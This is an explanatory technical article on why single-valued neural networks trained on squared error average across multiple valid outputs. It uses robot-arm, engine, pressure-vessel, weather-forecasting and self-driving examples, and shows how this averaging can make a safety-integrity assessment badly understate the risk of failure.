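# When one input has several valid outputs: how a single-valued neural network misleads a safety assessment, and what to do about it

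## Why one input can have several valid outputs

A robot arm with two links, which bends at a shoulder and an elbow, can often reach the same point with the elbow either up or down. The two joint angles therefore determine a single hand position, but calculating the angles from a desired hand position often gives two valid pairs.

Engineers train neural networks both for tasks with one valid output per input and for tasks with several. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training program adjusts them until the formula's outputs come close to those in a set of recorded examples. The usual kind of network returns one output for each input. If the examples for a robot arm include both elbow-up and elbow-down solutions for the same point, the usual training method pulls the network's output towards a position between the two, and an arm in that position misses the point.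 In a network that monitors an engine or a chemical plant, the in-between value can look safe when one of the real possibilities is not. The problem therefore concerns people who certify safety-critical systems as well as people who build robots.

### The basic terms

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, worked the arm out with links of length 0.8 and 0.2. Writing θ₁ for the shoulder angle and θ₂ for the elbow angle (180° is a straight elbow), the position of the hand is

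$$x_1 = 0.8\cos\theta_1 - 0.2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad x_2 = 0.8\sin\theta_1 - 0.2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

A *function* assigns exactly one output to each input, and these equations are a function from angles to positions. Solving them in reverse, from positions to angles, gives a *multivalued mapping*, a relation in which at least one input has two or more valid outputs. Each distinct group of valid outputs for an input is a *branch*. The number of branches can vary between inputs. Under Bishop's joint limits, the hand can reach some positions only with the elbow up, others only with the elbow down, and those in a region in between with either. A spot check at a few inputs can therefore miss the inputs that have several branches.

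*Regression* means fitting a model that predicts a numerical quantity. The *training loss* is the number that training is meant to minimize. In regression, it is usually the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the model's output and the recorded output. A *single-valued network* returns one output for each input and doesn't indicate any alternatives.

The *conditional distribution* p(t|x) better describes the data for a given input x, because it gives the probability of each output t given x. Its *mean* is the average of the outputs, weighted by their probability. Its *mode* is the most probable output, though people also use the word for each separate peak when there are several. For a target 0.917 from the shoulder, in a direction 45° above the horizontal, the elbow-up solution has a shoulder angle of about 56° and an elbow angle of 120°; for elbow-down the angles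 are 34° and 240°. If both occur equally often in the data, p(t|x) has two equal peaks and its mean is 45° and 180°. These angles give a straight arm that points directly at the target but puts the hand 0.083 beyond it. A sufficiently flexible network, trained on squared error with enough data, converges on this conditional mean.

### Where the extra outputs come from

In *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering*, Huang (2026) attributes multivalued data to inputs that do not contain enough information to determine the output. An input can lack this information for quite different reasons.

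Finding the arm's angles from its position is an *inverse problem*. A forward problem runs from causes to effects, such as from angles to position. An inverse problem runs from effects back to causes, and several causes can have the same effect. Machining also has inverse problems. *Machine learning enables roughness-driven inverse design of milling processes* (2026) groups milling data by the characteristics of the finished surface and plots the cutting speeds and feed rates behind each group. The plots show that substantially different settings produce similar surfaces, so a network that recommends settings for a required roughness has many correct answers. In Bishop's subtler example from spectroscopy, the task is to recover the positions, widths and heights of spectral lines from a measured spectrum. If two lines have the same position, exchanging their widths can leave the spectrum unchanged.

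A second cause is a variable missing from the input. Suppose a network predicts engine speed from a car's road speed. At 60 km/h the engine might turn at 4,000 revolutions per minute in second gear and at 2,000 in fourth. The gear determines which value is correct, but it is not among the inputs. A real network may have the same problem. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, assessed a network that grades sleep from electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity. The developers had collected data with different recorders and had not tested how far the recorders' measurements differed. If they do differ, the recorder is a missing variable, which is easy to overlook because it is part of the equipment rather than the patient.

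*Manifold Regression* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gives *hysteresis* as a typical physical example. In a system with hysteresis, the output depends on the path by which the system reached its present input. A steel bar inside a coil can stay magnetised in either direction at zero current, depending on which way the last strong current flowed. The history can be treated as a missing variable, but the present input doesn't contain it, so someone must have recorded it.

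One input can also have several valid outputs because the people who supplied the data were free to choose between them. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, describes how manufacturers fill the tables that set an engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. An engineer tunes the settings until satisfied that the engine is running optimally, which involves trade-offs between performance, emissions, economy and driveability. Two engineers, or one engineer on two different days, could choose different settings for the same load, speed and temperature. A network's training data may therefore contain two good outputs for one input.

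Disagreement among labellers looks similar, except that labellers are judging a fact and can be wrong about it. For example, clinicians divide a night's sleep into stages by applying written rules to the EEG. Paven reports that the field considers 80% agreement between two clinicians very good, which leaves a fifth of the material with two labels. How much harm averaging does then depends on how the developer codes the labels. Bishop shows that with one output per category, the averages are the probabilities of the categories, so the disagreement stays visible. If the labels are instead numbers on a scale of wakefulness, a stretch of sleep that one clinician scores as awake and another as deep sleep averages to a middle value that neither chose.

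### Why the cause matters

The cause determines what a developer can do about the problem. A developer can measure a missing variable, at least in principle. If the gear is among the inputs, for example, engine speed has one value again. Including enough of the recent past in the inputs often resolves hysteresis too. With a free choice, there is nothing in the engine to measure, but the developer can instead use only one engineer's tables, impose a convention, or keep all the answers and choose between them later. Clearer rules and second opinions remove some labelling disagreements, but may not remove all of them.

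Another difference probably matters more for safety. With the arm, the milling machine and the engine tables, "valid" means that the output would work, so any branch will do. A controller loses nothing by picking elbow-up where elbow-down was also possible, provided there is room for the elbow. With the unknown gear, the steel bar and the spectral lines, "valid" means only that the output is compatible with the input. Only one branch is true on a given occasion, and the input does not determine which. A monitor that reports 2,000 revolutions per minute when the engine is turning at 4,000 has made an error, even though 2,000 is a possible value for that road speed.

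### Branches, noise and too little data

Imprecise measuring instruments spread the recorded outputs around a single underlying value, so scatter alone is not evidence of branches. When there is only one underlying value, the mean is the right prediction.

Lin and Lin's main example separates the two effects neatly. They generate points along a spiral,

$$x = \alpha t\cos t, \qquad y = \alpha t\sin t + \text{noise},$$

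where t here marks the position along the curve. A vertical line through the spiral crosses several of its turns. Each crossing is a branch, and the noise is a small blur around each one. Ordinary regression has only one place to put both, the error term, so it treats the distance between the turns as if it were blur. When Lin and Lin fitted polynomials of degree one to three, the curves tended to run through the empty centre of the spiral. Smoothing splines, which are far more flexible, averaged across the turns, and splines forced through every point swung erratically between distant ones. A more flexible curve is evidently no cure while it remains a single-valued one.

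Having too little data is a different problem, which Paven illustrates with a deliberately simple example. The true relation is a straight line, t = x, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the only two data points happen to be (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The best-fitting line through them is flat, so it shows no relation between x and t. With 800 points, the fitted line is nearly the true one. The individual points are as noisy as before, but almost no uncertainty remains about the line.

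More training data does not correct the error a single-valued network makes when an input has several valid outputs. Huang built synthetic data from five fixed random networks, so that every input had five right outputs, trained a single-valued network on them, and measured the squared distance from its output to the nearest right answer. The average was 1.30 with 400 training samples and 1.34 with 2,500. When the network also received the true branch as an input during training, the average fell from 0.21 to 0.08 over the same range. The data were artificial and the five branches equally common, so the sizes of these errors don't carry over to any particular application. But the contrast is what one would expect, because more data only gives a more precise estimate of the mean of the five outputs, which is the wrong answer.

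A developer whose errors stop shrinking as the data grow can thus rule out scarce data as the main cause. The cause could still be noise or branches, since both leave an error that more data cannot remove. To distinguish them, the developer has to check whether the scattered outputs form one cluster or several.

Error bars do not solve this problem either. An error bar is an interval around a prediction that is likely to contain the true value. Nabney and colleagues distinguish error bars that reflect noise in the inputs, noise in the outputs, and uncertainty about the network's parameters, but none of these describes a gap between two branches. Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, lists "conflicting data", meaning identical inputs with different outputs, as a source of error, but says that the available methods for computing error bars all assume training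 data without it, so the conflict has to be dealt with first. Developers do not always check such assumptions. In the engine project, Nabney and colleagues found that the team had assumed bell-shaped noise of constant width without investigating whether this was true.

### How multivalued mappings became a safety question

Bishop introduced the *mixture density network* in a February 1994 report from Aston University, with the aim of improving prediction. The network outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves that together describe p(t|x). The method is still taught, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) includes a section and a tutorial on it.

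The safety question came from Lloyd's Register, which has certified ships since 1760 and later began certifying much other equipment. It expected neural networks to appear in safety-related products, and it could be liable if a system it had certified failed under the conditions the certificate covered. Its usual methods of assessing software did not fully cover neural networks, because developers train a network from data and have no rigorous specification of what it should compute. The company therefore commissioned a three-year project from Aston's neural computing group. Paven's thesis of September 1996 reports the first year's work, and Nabney and colleagues presented the initial results at the SafeComp conference in 1997. The group also ran a related three-year project backed by Lloyd's Register, AEA Technology, British Aerospace and the research council EPSRC.

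Paven's rules of good practice include a warning that the function to be modelled may be multivalued, in which case an ordinary network will compute a mean that "may differ dramatically from a possible output value". A year later Fischer called multivalued functions "an important cause of failure" and added their detection to the guidelines for assessors. Assessors then had to check for what had previously been treated as a modelling problem for the developer.

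The project also supplied terms to describe how much harm an undetected branch can do. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fischer, using a draft of the international standard IEC 1508, relates the numerical part of that evidence to safety integrity levels, which are bands for the probability that a system fails to perform its function when needed. The band is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at level 1, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

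To compute such a figure one needs a *failure boundary*, the output value beyond which the system is in a dangerous state. Paven's example is the highest number of revolutions per minute that an engine can endure before breaking down, a limit which is the same in every gear. The *failure probability* is then the probability that the true output lies beyond the boundary without the network showing it. On Paven's definition the network does show it if any part of the error bar reaches across the boundary. A failure goes undetected when the whole bar, drawn two standard deviations either side of the prediction, lies on the safe side and the true value does not. In symbols,

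$$P_{\text{failure}} = \iint_{F} p(t\mid x)\,p(x)\,dt\,dx,$$

where F is the set of all such undetected cases and p(x) describes how often each input occurs. For every input one takes the probability of an undetected dangerous output, and then averages over the inputs the system will meet in operation.

The calculation is only as accurate as its p(t|x). In their worked procedures, Paven and Fischer both took p(t|x) to be a single bell curve, but that assumption fails when the mapping is multivalued.

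## What a network trained on squared error returns

Suppose the car in the engine-speed example is equally often in second gear (4,000 revolutions per minute) and in fourth (2,000). If a network whose only input is the road speed returns 2,000, it is right half the time and wrong by 2,000 the other half, so its average squared error is 2,000,000. If it returns 3,000, it is always wrong by 1,000, so its average squared error is 1,000,000. Training on squared error therefore favours 3,000, even though it is wrong in both gears.

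### Why the best prediction is the conditional mean

The same holds for any distribution of outputs. Take one input x, and write f for the network's output and m for the conditional mean. The error f − t is the sum of f − m and m − t, so its square is

$$(f-t)^2 = (f-m)^2 + 2(f-m)(m-t) + (m-t)^2.$$

Now average both sides over the possible values of t. For a given x, f and m are fixed numbers, so the middle term becomes 2(f − m) times the average of m − t. That average is zero, because m is by definition the average of t. Averaging what remains over all inputs gives

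$$E = \underbrace{\int (f(x)-m(x))^2\,p(x)\,dx}_{\text{reducible error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int \operatorname{var}(t\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx}_{\text{leftover variance}}.$$

Bishop derived this split for networks with any number of outputs. Only the reducible error contains f. It is never negative, and it is zero when f equals m at every input that occurs. The leftover variance measures how far the recorded outputs spread around their mean, and adjusting the network does not change it. In the engine example it is 1,000,000, a standard deviation of 1,000 revolutions per minute.

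The derivation does not assume a bell curve, so the conditional mean is the optimum whatever the shape of the data, though one might expect squared error to suit only bell-shaped data, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) remark in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists. However, as Bishop points out, least squares cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance. A developer who trains the engine network and then measures its remaining error learns that the speed is 3,000, give or take 1,000, but would get the same two numbers for an engine whose speed really did scatter around 3,000.

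The mean also depends on how often each branch occurs in the training data. If the car is in fourth gear 90% of the time, the mean is 2,200, which is close to a valid value. Duarte and colleagues warn that a classifier's probabilities reflect the mix of categories in its training set, which may differ from the mix in operation. The same applies to a regression network's output. A developer who balances the two gears in the training data moves the output from 2,200 to 3,000 without any change in the car.

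With two well-separated branches, the mean can be an extremely improbable value. *DiffoR* (2026), on predicting how long users watch, includes a proof that the probability density at the mean falls exponentially as the branches move apart. For two equally common bell curves of standard deviation σ, with centres a distance Δ apart, the density at the midpoint is about

$$2\,e^{-\Delta^2/8\sigma^2}$$

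times the height of either peak. If the engine speed in each gear had a standard deviation of 200, a reading near 3,000 would be some 130,000 times less likely than one near 2,000. Yet a model that describes the same data with a single bell curve treats 3,000 as the likeliest value of all. Nguyen, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Anomaly Detection With Multiple-Hypotheses Predictions*, show the equivalent for images. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on photographs of metal surfaces. The reconstructions were blurred because they were largely averages. The model gave these blurred images the highest probability, although they should have counted as anomalies.

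### Why more data, more units or another optimiser does not help

A network with more units can follow the conditional mean more closely, and a better optimiser gets nearer to the minimum. Like more data, these changes reduce only the reducible error, which is zero once f equals m.

Huang tested two network sizes on synthetic data with five right outputs for every input. The larger network, with six layers of 128 units, did no better than the smaller one, with three layers of 64. The larger network's squared distance to the nearest right answer was 1.41 with 400 training samples and 1.33 with 2,500. With ten right outputs per input, the figure stayed at about 1.5 for both sizes. With five, the training error stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 throughout, whereas networks that received the true branch as an input got below 0.02. An overfitted network has a low training error and a high test error,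 but here both were high and changed little.

A low training error does not prove that the mapping is single-valued, however. Two recorded inputs are rarely identical, so a very flexible network can pass through a point on one branch and then through a neighbouring point on another. It then memorises the examples, and its training error falls below the leftover variance. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, fitted networks to pure noise without regularization, the usual restraint on overcomplicated fits. Between neighbouring training points, an ordinary network's output took every intermediate value. At a new input, a network that has memorised its examples could therefore return a value from either branch or from the gap between them.

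The textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* describes the leftover variance as the irreducible minimum of the loss and says it can be regarded as noise. But it is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, and adding the gear as an input would remove most of it. Calling it noise too early may discourage the developer from looking for the missing variable.

### The same data in two directions

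Bishop illustrated the problem with artificial data from the formula

$$x = t + 0.3\sin(2\pi t) + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The data set had 1,000 points, with t at equal intervals from 0 to 1. Predicting x from t is the forward problem, and a network with five hidden units (the units between the input and the output) fitted it very well. The network's size, its starting weights and the details of training made little difference.

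Bishop then used the same 1,000 points to predict t from x. The best result, from a network with 20 hidden units after "some careful optimization", was still a very poor fit, and other attempts were often significantly worse. The noise and the amount of data were the same in both directions, so neither can explain the difference.

In the formula without noise, x rises to about 0.59 as t increases to 0.34, falls to 0.41 at t = 0.66, and then rises again. Every x between 0.41 and 0.59 therefore has three valid values of t. At x = 0.5, they are about 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79. The middle branch accounts for 45% of the data there and each outer branch for 27%, because the curve is less steep in the middle, so more of the evenly spaced points fall near the same x. The outer values are equally far from 0.50 and have equal shares of the data, so the mean of t is exactly 0.50.

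A developer who checks this prediction by putting t = 0.50 back into the formula gets x = 0.5, as required. The output is valid, but t has a different value more than half the time, and the network's output doesn't show this. *DiffoR* extends its proof to more than two branches on the ground that the mean lies between them, but with three branches the mean can lie on one, as it does here.

Adding the noise back changes the result. At x = 0.5 the noise fills the gaps, and t can be anything from about 0.15 to 0.85. But at x = 0.65, t lies either between 0.25 and 0.44 or between 0.82 and 0.91, and the mean is about 0.51, well inside the gap. Putting 0.51 into the formula gives x = 0.49 before noise, which is 0.16 from the actual input. The noise never exceeds 0.1, so t = 0.51 could not have produced this input. A network that had learned the mean perfectly would therefore pass a check at 0.5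 and fail the same check at 0.65.

Averaging can even remove the whole relationship between input and output. *An implicit function learning approach for parametric modal regression* (Pan, Imani and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of points scattered around a circle of radius 1. At any horizontal position, a point is equally likely to be on the upper or the lower half, so the mean height is always zero. The best squared-error prediction is therefore a flat line through the centre, and someone looking at it might conclude that the two coordinates are unrelated.

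### How far the robot arm misses

The two-link arm turns the averaging into a distance one can calculate. From the equations for the hand's position, its distance r from the shoulder satisfies

$$r^2 = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 - 2(0.8)(0.2)\cos\theta_2 = 0.68 - 0.32\cos\theta_2.$$

The elbow-up and elbow-down solutions for a target have elbow angles equally far on either side of 180°, and shoulder angles equally far on either side of the target's direction. Their average is therefore a straight arm that points at the target, with the hand at a distance of 1 from the shoulder. For a target at distance r, the hand overshoots by 1 − r. This error is zero at full reach, where the two solutions coincide, and grows as the target gets closer to the shoulder. Bishop limited the elbow to between 90° and 270°, so the closest targets are √0.68, or about 0.825, from the shoulder. The hand overshoots these by about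 0.175, which is nearly the length of the short link.

Bishop drew 1,000 pairs of joint angles at random within the limits, calculated the hand positions, and trained networks to recover the angles from those positions. He tested the networks on another 1,000 pairs. Each network had between 5 and 30 hidden units and trained for 3,000 cycles. To score a prediction, Bishop put the predicted angles back into the equations and measured how far the hand was from its target. This is fairer than comparing angles, because an elbow-up answer that reaches the target counts as correct even if the recorded solution was elbow-down.

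All the networks performed similarly. The best, with 20 hidden units, had a root-mean-square positioning error (the square root of the average squared distance) of 0.0578, compared with 0.0053 for a mixture density network on the same data. Bishop kept each network at the point in training when its test error was lowest, so 0.0578 is, if anything, slightly too low.

The arm's geometry predicts nearly the same figure. With joint angles drawn as in the experiment, about 69% of the targets can be reached both ways. A network that returned the exact conditional mean would overshoot those and reach the rest perfectly, for an RMS error of about 0.058. The agreement is partly luck, because Bishop's network also made errors at targets with only one solution that were smaller but still large.

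Those extra errors arise because the output of an ordinary network changes continuously with its input. Suppose the hand follows an arc 0.917 from the shoulder, starting 70° above the horizontal and ending at 15°. At the start, the joint limits allow only the elbow-down solution, with an elbow angle of 240°. At the end, they allow only elbow-up, at 120°. A continuous output has to pass through 180° somewhere along the arc, where the arm is straight and the hand misses by 0.083. This would happen even if the training data contained only one solution for each target, because the correct output jumps and the network can at best approximate the jump with a steep slope.

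How much a steep slope matters depends on the task. Florence and colleagues isolated the effect with a simulated particle that had to approach one goal and then switch to another. They compared an ordinary squared-error network with an *implicit model*, which scores candidate outputs and selects the best, so its output can jump. With 2,000 demonstrations, the ordinary network reached a 95% success rate in up to 8 dimensions, and the implicit model in up to 16. The ordinary network did much worse on a task in *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022), where the correct goal changed abruptly as one of two goals moved sideways. It settled at a point between the goals and rarely reached either, while the implicit model reached the correct goal half the time.

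### Other losses, and ensembles

The best output depends on the choice of loss. For the engine at 60 km/h, the alternatives to squared error compare as follows.

| Training loss | Both gears equally common | Fourth gear 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| Absolute error | Any value from 2,000 to 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Hit-or-miss | Near 2,000 or near 4,000 | Near 2,000 |
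| Classification over bins | 50% near 2,000, 50% near 4,000 | 70% near 2,000, 30% near 4,000 |

The best prediction under absolute error is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. When both gears are equally common, every value between 2,000 and 4,000 has the same average absolute error, so the result depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting weights. When one gear is more common, the median is a valid speed. In Bishop's artificial data, the median at x = 0.65 is about 0.39, which is also valid but leaves out the upper branch.

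Duarte and colleagues give sensitivity to outliers as the reason for replacing squared error with absolute error, or with the Huber loss, a compromise between the two. This should worry a safety assessor because a rare branch looks just like a group of outliers in a data set. A loss that reduces the influence of bad measurements will also reduce the influence of a rare but real state of the plant.

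*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* considers the loss |f − t|^q, whose optimum is the mean for q = 2, the median for q = 1, and the mode in the limit as q approaches 0. Training a network to return the mode by taking that limit is hard in practice. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss function has the mode as its optimum for every distribution with a single highest peak. Dearborn and Frongillo extended this result in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), showing that under fairly weak conditions one cannot even calculate the mode from a finite set of other quantities that a loss function does yield.

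The nearest substitute is a hit-or-miss loss, which is 0 if the prediction falls within a distance ε of the recorded output and 1 otherwise. The best prediction under this loss is the centre of the most probable interval of width 2ε. Dearborn and Frongillo recount Heinrich's simulation of a distribution with two peaks, one higher than the other. For each of six values of ε, the estimate was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, which is worse than chance. The loss is also hard to train with, because ordinary methods adjust the network by following the slope of the loss, and a loss that is always 0 or 1 has no slope to follow. Even a perfect estimate of the mode would give only one branch.

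A classifier can keep the valid outputs separate. The developer divides the range of outputs into bins and trains the network to predict which bin the output falls in. The usual classification loss also leads to conditional averages, but these are harmless because each one is the probability of a bin, just as a sleep-stage classifier has one output for the probability of each stage.

*Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) applies this method to networks that store scientific data. It measures uncertainty by the variance of the predicted distribution and adds a squared-error term that keeps the distribution's mean close to the true value. This approach is reasonable when there is one true value. With several branches, a user who reads only the mean and variance gets 3,000 and 1,000 again, even though the network's full output contains both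 peaks.

The number of bins grows quickly when a network predicts several quantities at once. With 100 bins for each of the arm's two angles, a classifier over pairs of angles needs 10,000 bins. Two separate classifiers need only 200 in total, but they lose the information about which shoulder angle belongs with which elbow angle.

Other losses compare a predicted distribution with the observed outputs. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tests losses based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Standard models failed abruptly when the data changed from one peak to two, but minimising the Wasserstein distance was enough to recover the shape of the distribution. This requires a network that outputs a distribution, so replacing the loss alone does not fix a single-valued network.

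Developers often train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and average their outputs. If every member has converged on the conditional mean, the average is also the conditional mean, and the members' close agreement gives no information about the branches. Suppose instead that, after training, half the members return 2,000 and half return 4,000. When the gears are equally common, each member has an average squared error of 2,000,000, while the average of their outputs, 3,000, has an error of 1,000,000. A developer who selects models by squared error would therefore keep the average and discard the individual outputs, which were the only evidence of two branches.

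## How the average hides a hazard

To certify a system, an assessor needs to estimate how often it will be in a dangerous state without anyone noticing. A single-valued network gives the assessor only a mean, perhaps with an error bar. If one of the valid outputs averaged into that mean is dangerous, the estimated risk can be far too low.

### The failure calculation

When outputs above a failure boundary b are dangerous, the failure probability defined earlier takes the form that Fischer uses:

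$$P_{\text{failure}} = \int P(t > b\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

As before, inputs whose error bar reaches across the boundary don't count.

If the outputs for a given input follow a single bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), as Fischer assumes, then

$$P(t > b\mid x) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-m(x)}{s(x)}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

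A network may have dozens of inputs, so evaluating the integral on a regular grid would take too long. Fischer uses Monte Carlo integration instead. One picks N random points in the space of possible inputs, works out g = P(t > b|x)p(x) at each, and multiplies the average by the volume V of the space:

$$P_{\text{failure}} \approx V\left(\langle g\rangle \pm \sqrt{\frac{\langle g^2\rangle-\langle g\rangle^2}{N}}\right).$$

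The margin of error shrinks as N grows, although Fischer warns that it is only approximate.

Fischer suggests modelling the input distribution p(x) with a mixture of several bell curves, but uses only one for the outputs, which makes the calculation wrong when the mapping is multivalued. Drawing more random points doesn't help, because it only makes the integral of the wrong function more precise. Fischer did not try the calculation on a real system, and listed an industrial example as future work.

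### A rare dangerous branch

Suppose a network predicts the pressure in a vessel, on a scale where anything above 0.80 is dangerous. At a certain sensor reading, the pressure is 0.30 with probability 0.98 and 0.90 with probability 0.02, depending on whether a valve has stuck, which the sensor doesn't detect. Each value has noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

The mean and variance at this reading are

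$$m = 0.98(0.30)+0.02(0.90) = 0.312,$$

$$s^2 = 0.03^2 + 0.98(0.02)(0.60)^2 \approx 0.0080,$$

so the standard deviation is 0.089. The boundary is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian puts only about 2 in 100 million of its probability that far out. The true probability is about 2 in 100, because nearly all of the upper branch lies beyond 0.80. The Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of about 900,000.

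It gets worse if the developer has only the leftover variance from squared-error training, which, as Bishop points out, is a single figure for the whole data set. Suppose 5% of inputs have two branches like this one, and the rest have a single branch with the same noise. The pooled variance is then

$$0.03^2 + 0.05(0.98)(0.02)(0.60)^2 \approx 0.00125,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.035. The boundary is now 13.8 standard deviations away.

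| Description of the output at this reading | Error bar (two standard deviations either side) | Probability beyond 0.80 | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches (the truth) | None | 2 in 100 | 1 |
| Gaussian, variance for this input | 0.13 to 0.49 | 2 in 100 million | Beyond 4 |
| Gaussian, variance pooled over all inputs | 0.24 to 0.38 | About 10⁻⁴³ | Beyond 4 |

Level 4, the most demanding in Fischer's table, goes down to 1 failure in 100,000 demands. The better of the two Gaussian estimates is about 450 times lower than that limit, but the true figure falls in the least demanding level.

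A safety integrity level applies to the whole system, so the average over all inputs matters more than any single reading. If 5% of inputs have two branches, the true failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, on the border between levels 2 and 3. A Monte Carlo run with 10,000 inputs drawn in their natural proportions would typically estimate it at about 1 in a billion, even with the right variance at every input. The margin of error would be about 4%, so this reassuring estimate would also look precise.

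The Gaussian estimate is less wrong when the dangerous branch is more common. If both branches were equally common, the mean would be 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.30. The Gaussian would then put the probability of danger at 25%, against a true 50%, and the error bar would extend well past the boundary. With the numbers used here, an error bar of two standard deviations reaches the boundary at 0.80 only if the dangerous branch has a probability of at least about 14%. Below that, the danger goes undetected. The method therefore works tolerably for common dangers but fails for rare ones, which a safety case most needs to quantify.

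The remedy within the calculation is to replace the single Gaussian with a mixture that has a term for each branch.

### When the average is itself the danger

The opposite error occurs when every branch is safe but their average is not. Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle 1 metre wide. In half the demonstrations it passes 1 metre to the left of the obstacle's centre, and in the other half 1 metre to the right, with a spread of 0.1 metres. A network trained on these demonstrations with squared error learns to drive straight at the obstacle.

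The Gaussian calculation is wrong here too, in a different way. The pooled demonstrations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 metre, so a Gaussian gives a 38% chance of being within half a metre of the centre. The demonstrators are almost never that close to the centre, but the network always is. An assessor who estimates risk from the demonstrations, however well, will miss the collision, because the network does something none of the demonstrators did.

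Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, where drones fly through forests and collapsed buildings. They trained a network in simulation to imitate a planner that had a complete map of the obstacles. For each situation, the planner sampled about 50,000 candidate paths and kept the best three. The network also predicted three paths, each with an estimated collision cost. A version that predicted only one path performed worse, which Loquercio and colleagues attribute to averaging the expert paths, because the average path often hit an obstacle.

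In a controller like this, the network's output directly determines what the machine does, so a bad average shows up as a crash, and testing has a fair chance of finding it. But a monitor with a rare dangerous branch can run for a long time without any visible fault.

### Cases from weather forecasting and driving

Weather forecasting provides the best measurements of how averages understate extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models had larger errors than HRES for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The sample for 2020 alone contained about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models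 still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. AI models trained on squared error predict the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be extreme. They also show that averaging alone can mute extremes, even in forecasts made without AI. ECMWF also runs its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. When a heat record occurred, HRES had forecast a higher temperature than the mean of those runs in more than 80% of cases.

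Wessel and colleagues then compared models that return many possible outcomes. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every physics-based run. For two AI models, 9–17% and 11–21% of the records were hotter than every run. So not all neural networks have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues measured.

The mean contains useful information, even though it is a mistake to read it as the outcome. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies a statistical recalibration to each single-valued forecast, using past outcomes to convert it into a distribution. It finds that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were then the most informative about extremes in most settings. However, recalibration needs a mean that moves noticeably when the danger rises. That is plausible for a heatwave, where the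 whole distribution shifts. In the pressure example, the stuck valve moves the mean only from 0.300 to 0.312, and many harmless readings could also have a mean of 0.312.

Self-driving cars have been in collisions after predicting another vehicle's path wrongly. In June 2022 a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard. The other car went straight on and hit it. Claims Journal (2023) reports that two people were injured. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers 80 vehicles and mentions one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. That is about 8 in a million, although a single event gives only a rough rate. Cruise maintained that the software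 had chosen the less serious of two risks.

In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph. According to the recall report from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the rear section of the bus was blocking the car's view of the front section. The software inferred that the bus was still moving forward when it was slowing down. The hidden front section was a missing variable, like the gear in the engine example.

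In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two trucks pointed in different directions. Both cars ran the same software, so the second was not an independent check on the first.

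Neither company described the type of model that made these predictions, so the collisions are not evidence of averaging. Software can also fail by predicting one possible outcome and ignoring the others. The collisions do show that leaving a plausible alternative out of a prediction can cause a crash, and that the situations in which this happens can be very rare.

### Low test error

In the pressure example, the best possible network has a root-mean-square error of 0.035. Without the dangerous branch, the error would be 0.030. A developer would hardly notice the difference, and might attribute it to a slightly noisier sensor. Only 1 example in 1,000 comes from the dangerous branch, so a random test set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none.

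When several branches are common, the wrong model can have the lower test error. In *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026) generated data from x = z² + noise, with z spread evenly between −5 and 5, and trained models to recover z from x. Apart from noise, z could be either the positive or the negative square root of x. An ordinary squared-error network had the lowest root-mean-square error, 2.877, against 4.062 for a mixture density network. But the ordinary network returned roughly 0 for every input. Its error is practically the standard deviation of z, so it had learned nothing from x, even though x nearly determines the size of z. The mixture density network scored worse because picking a value at random from the correct distribution gives, on average, twice the squared error of predicting the mean.

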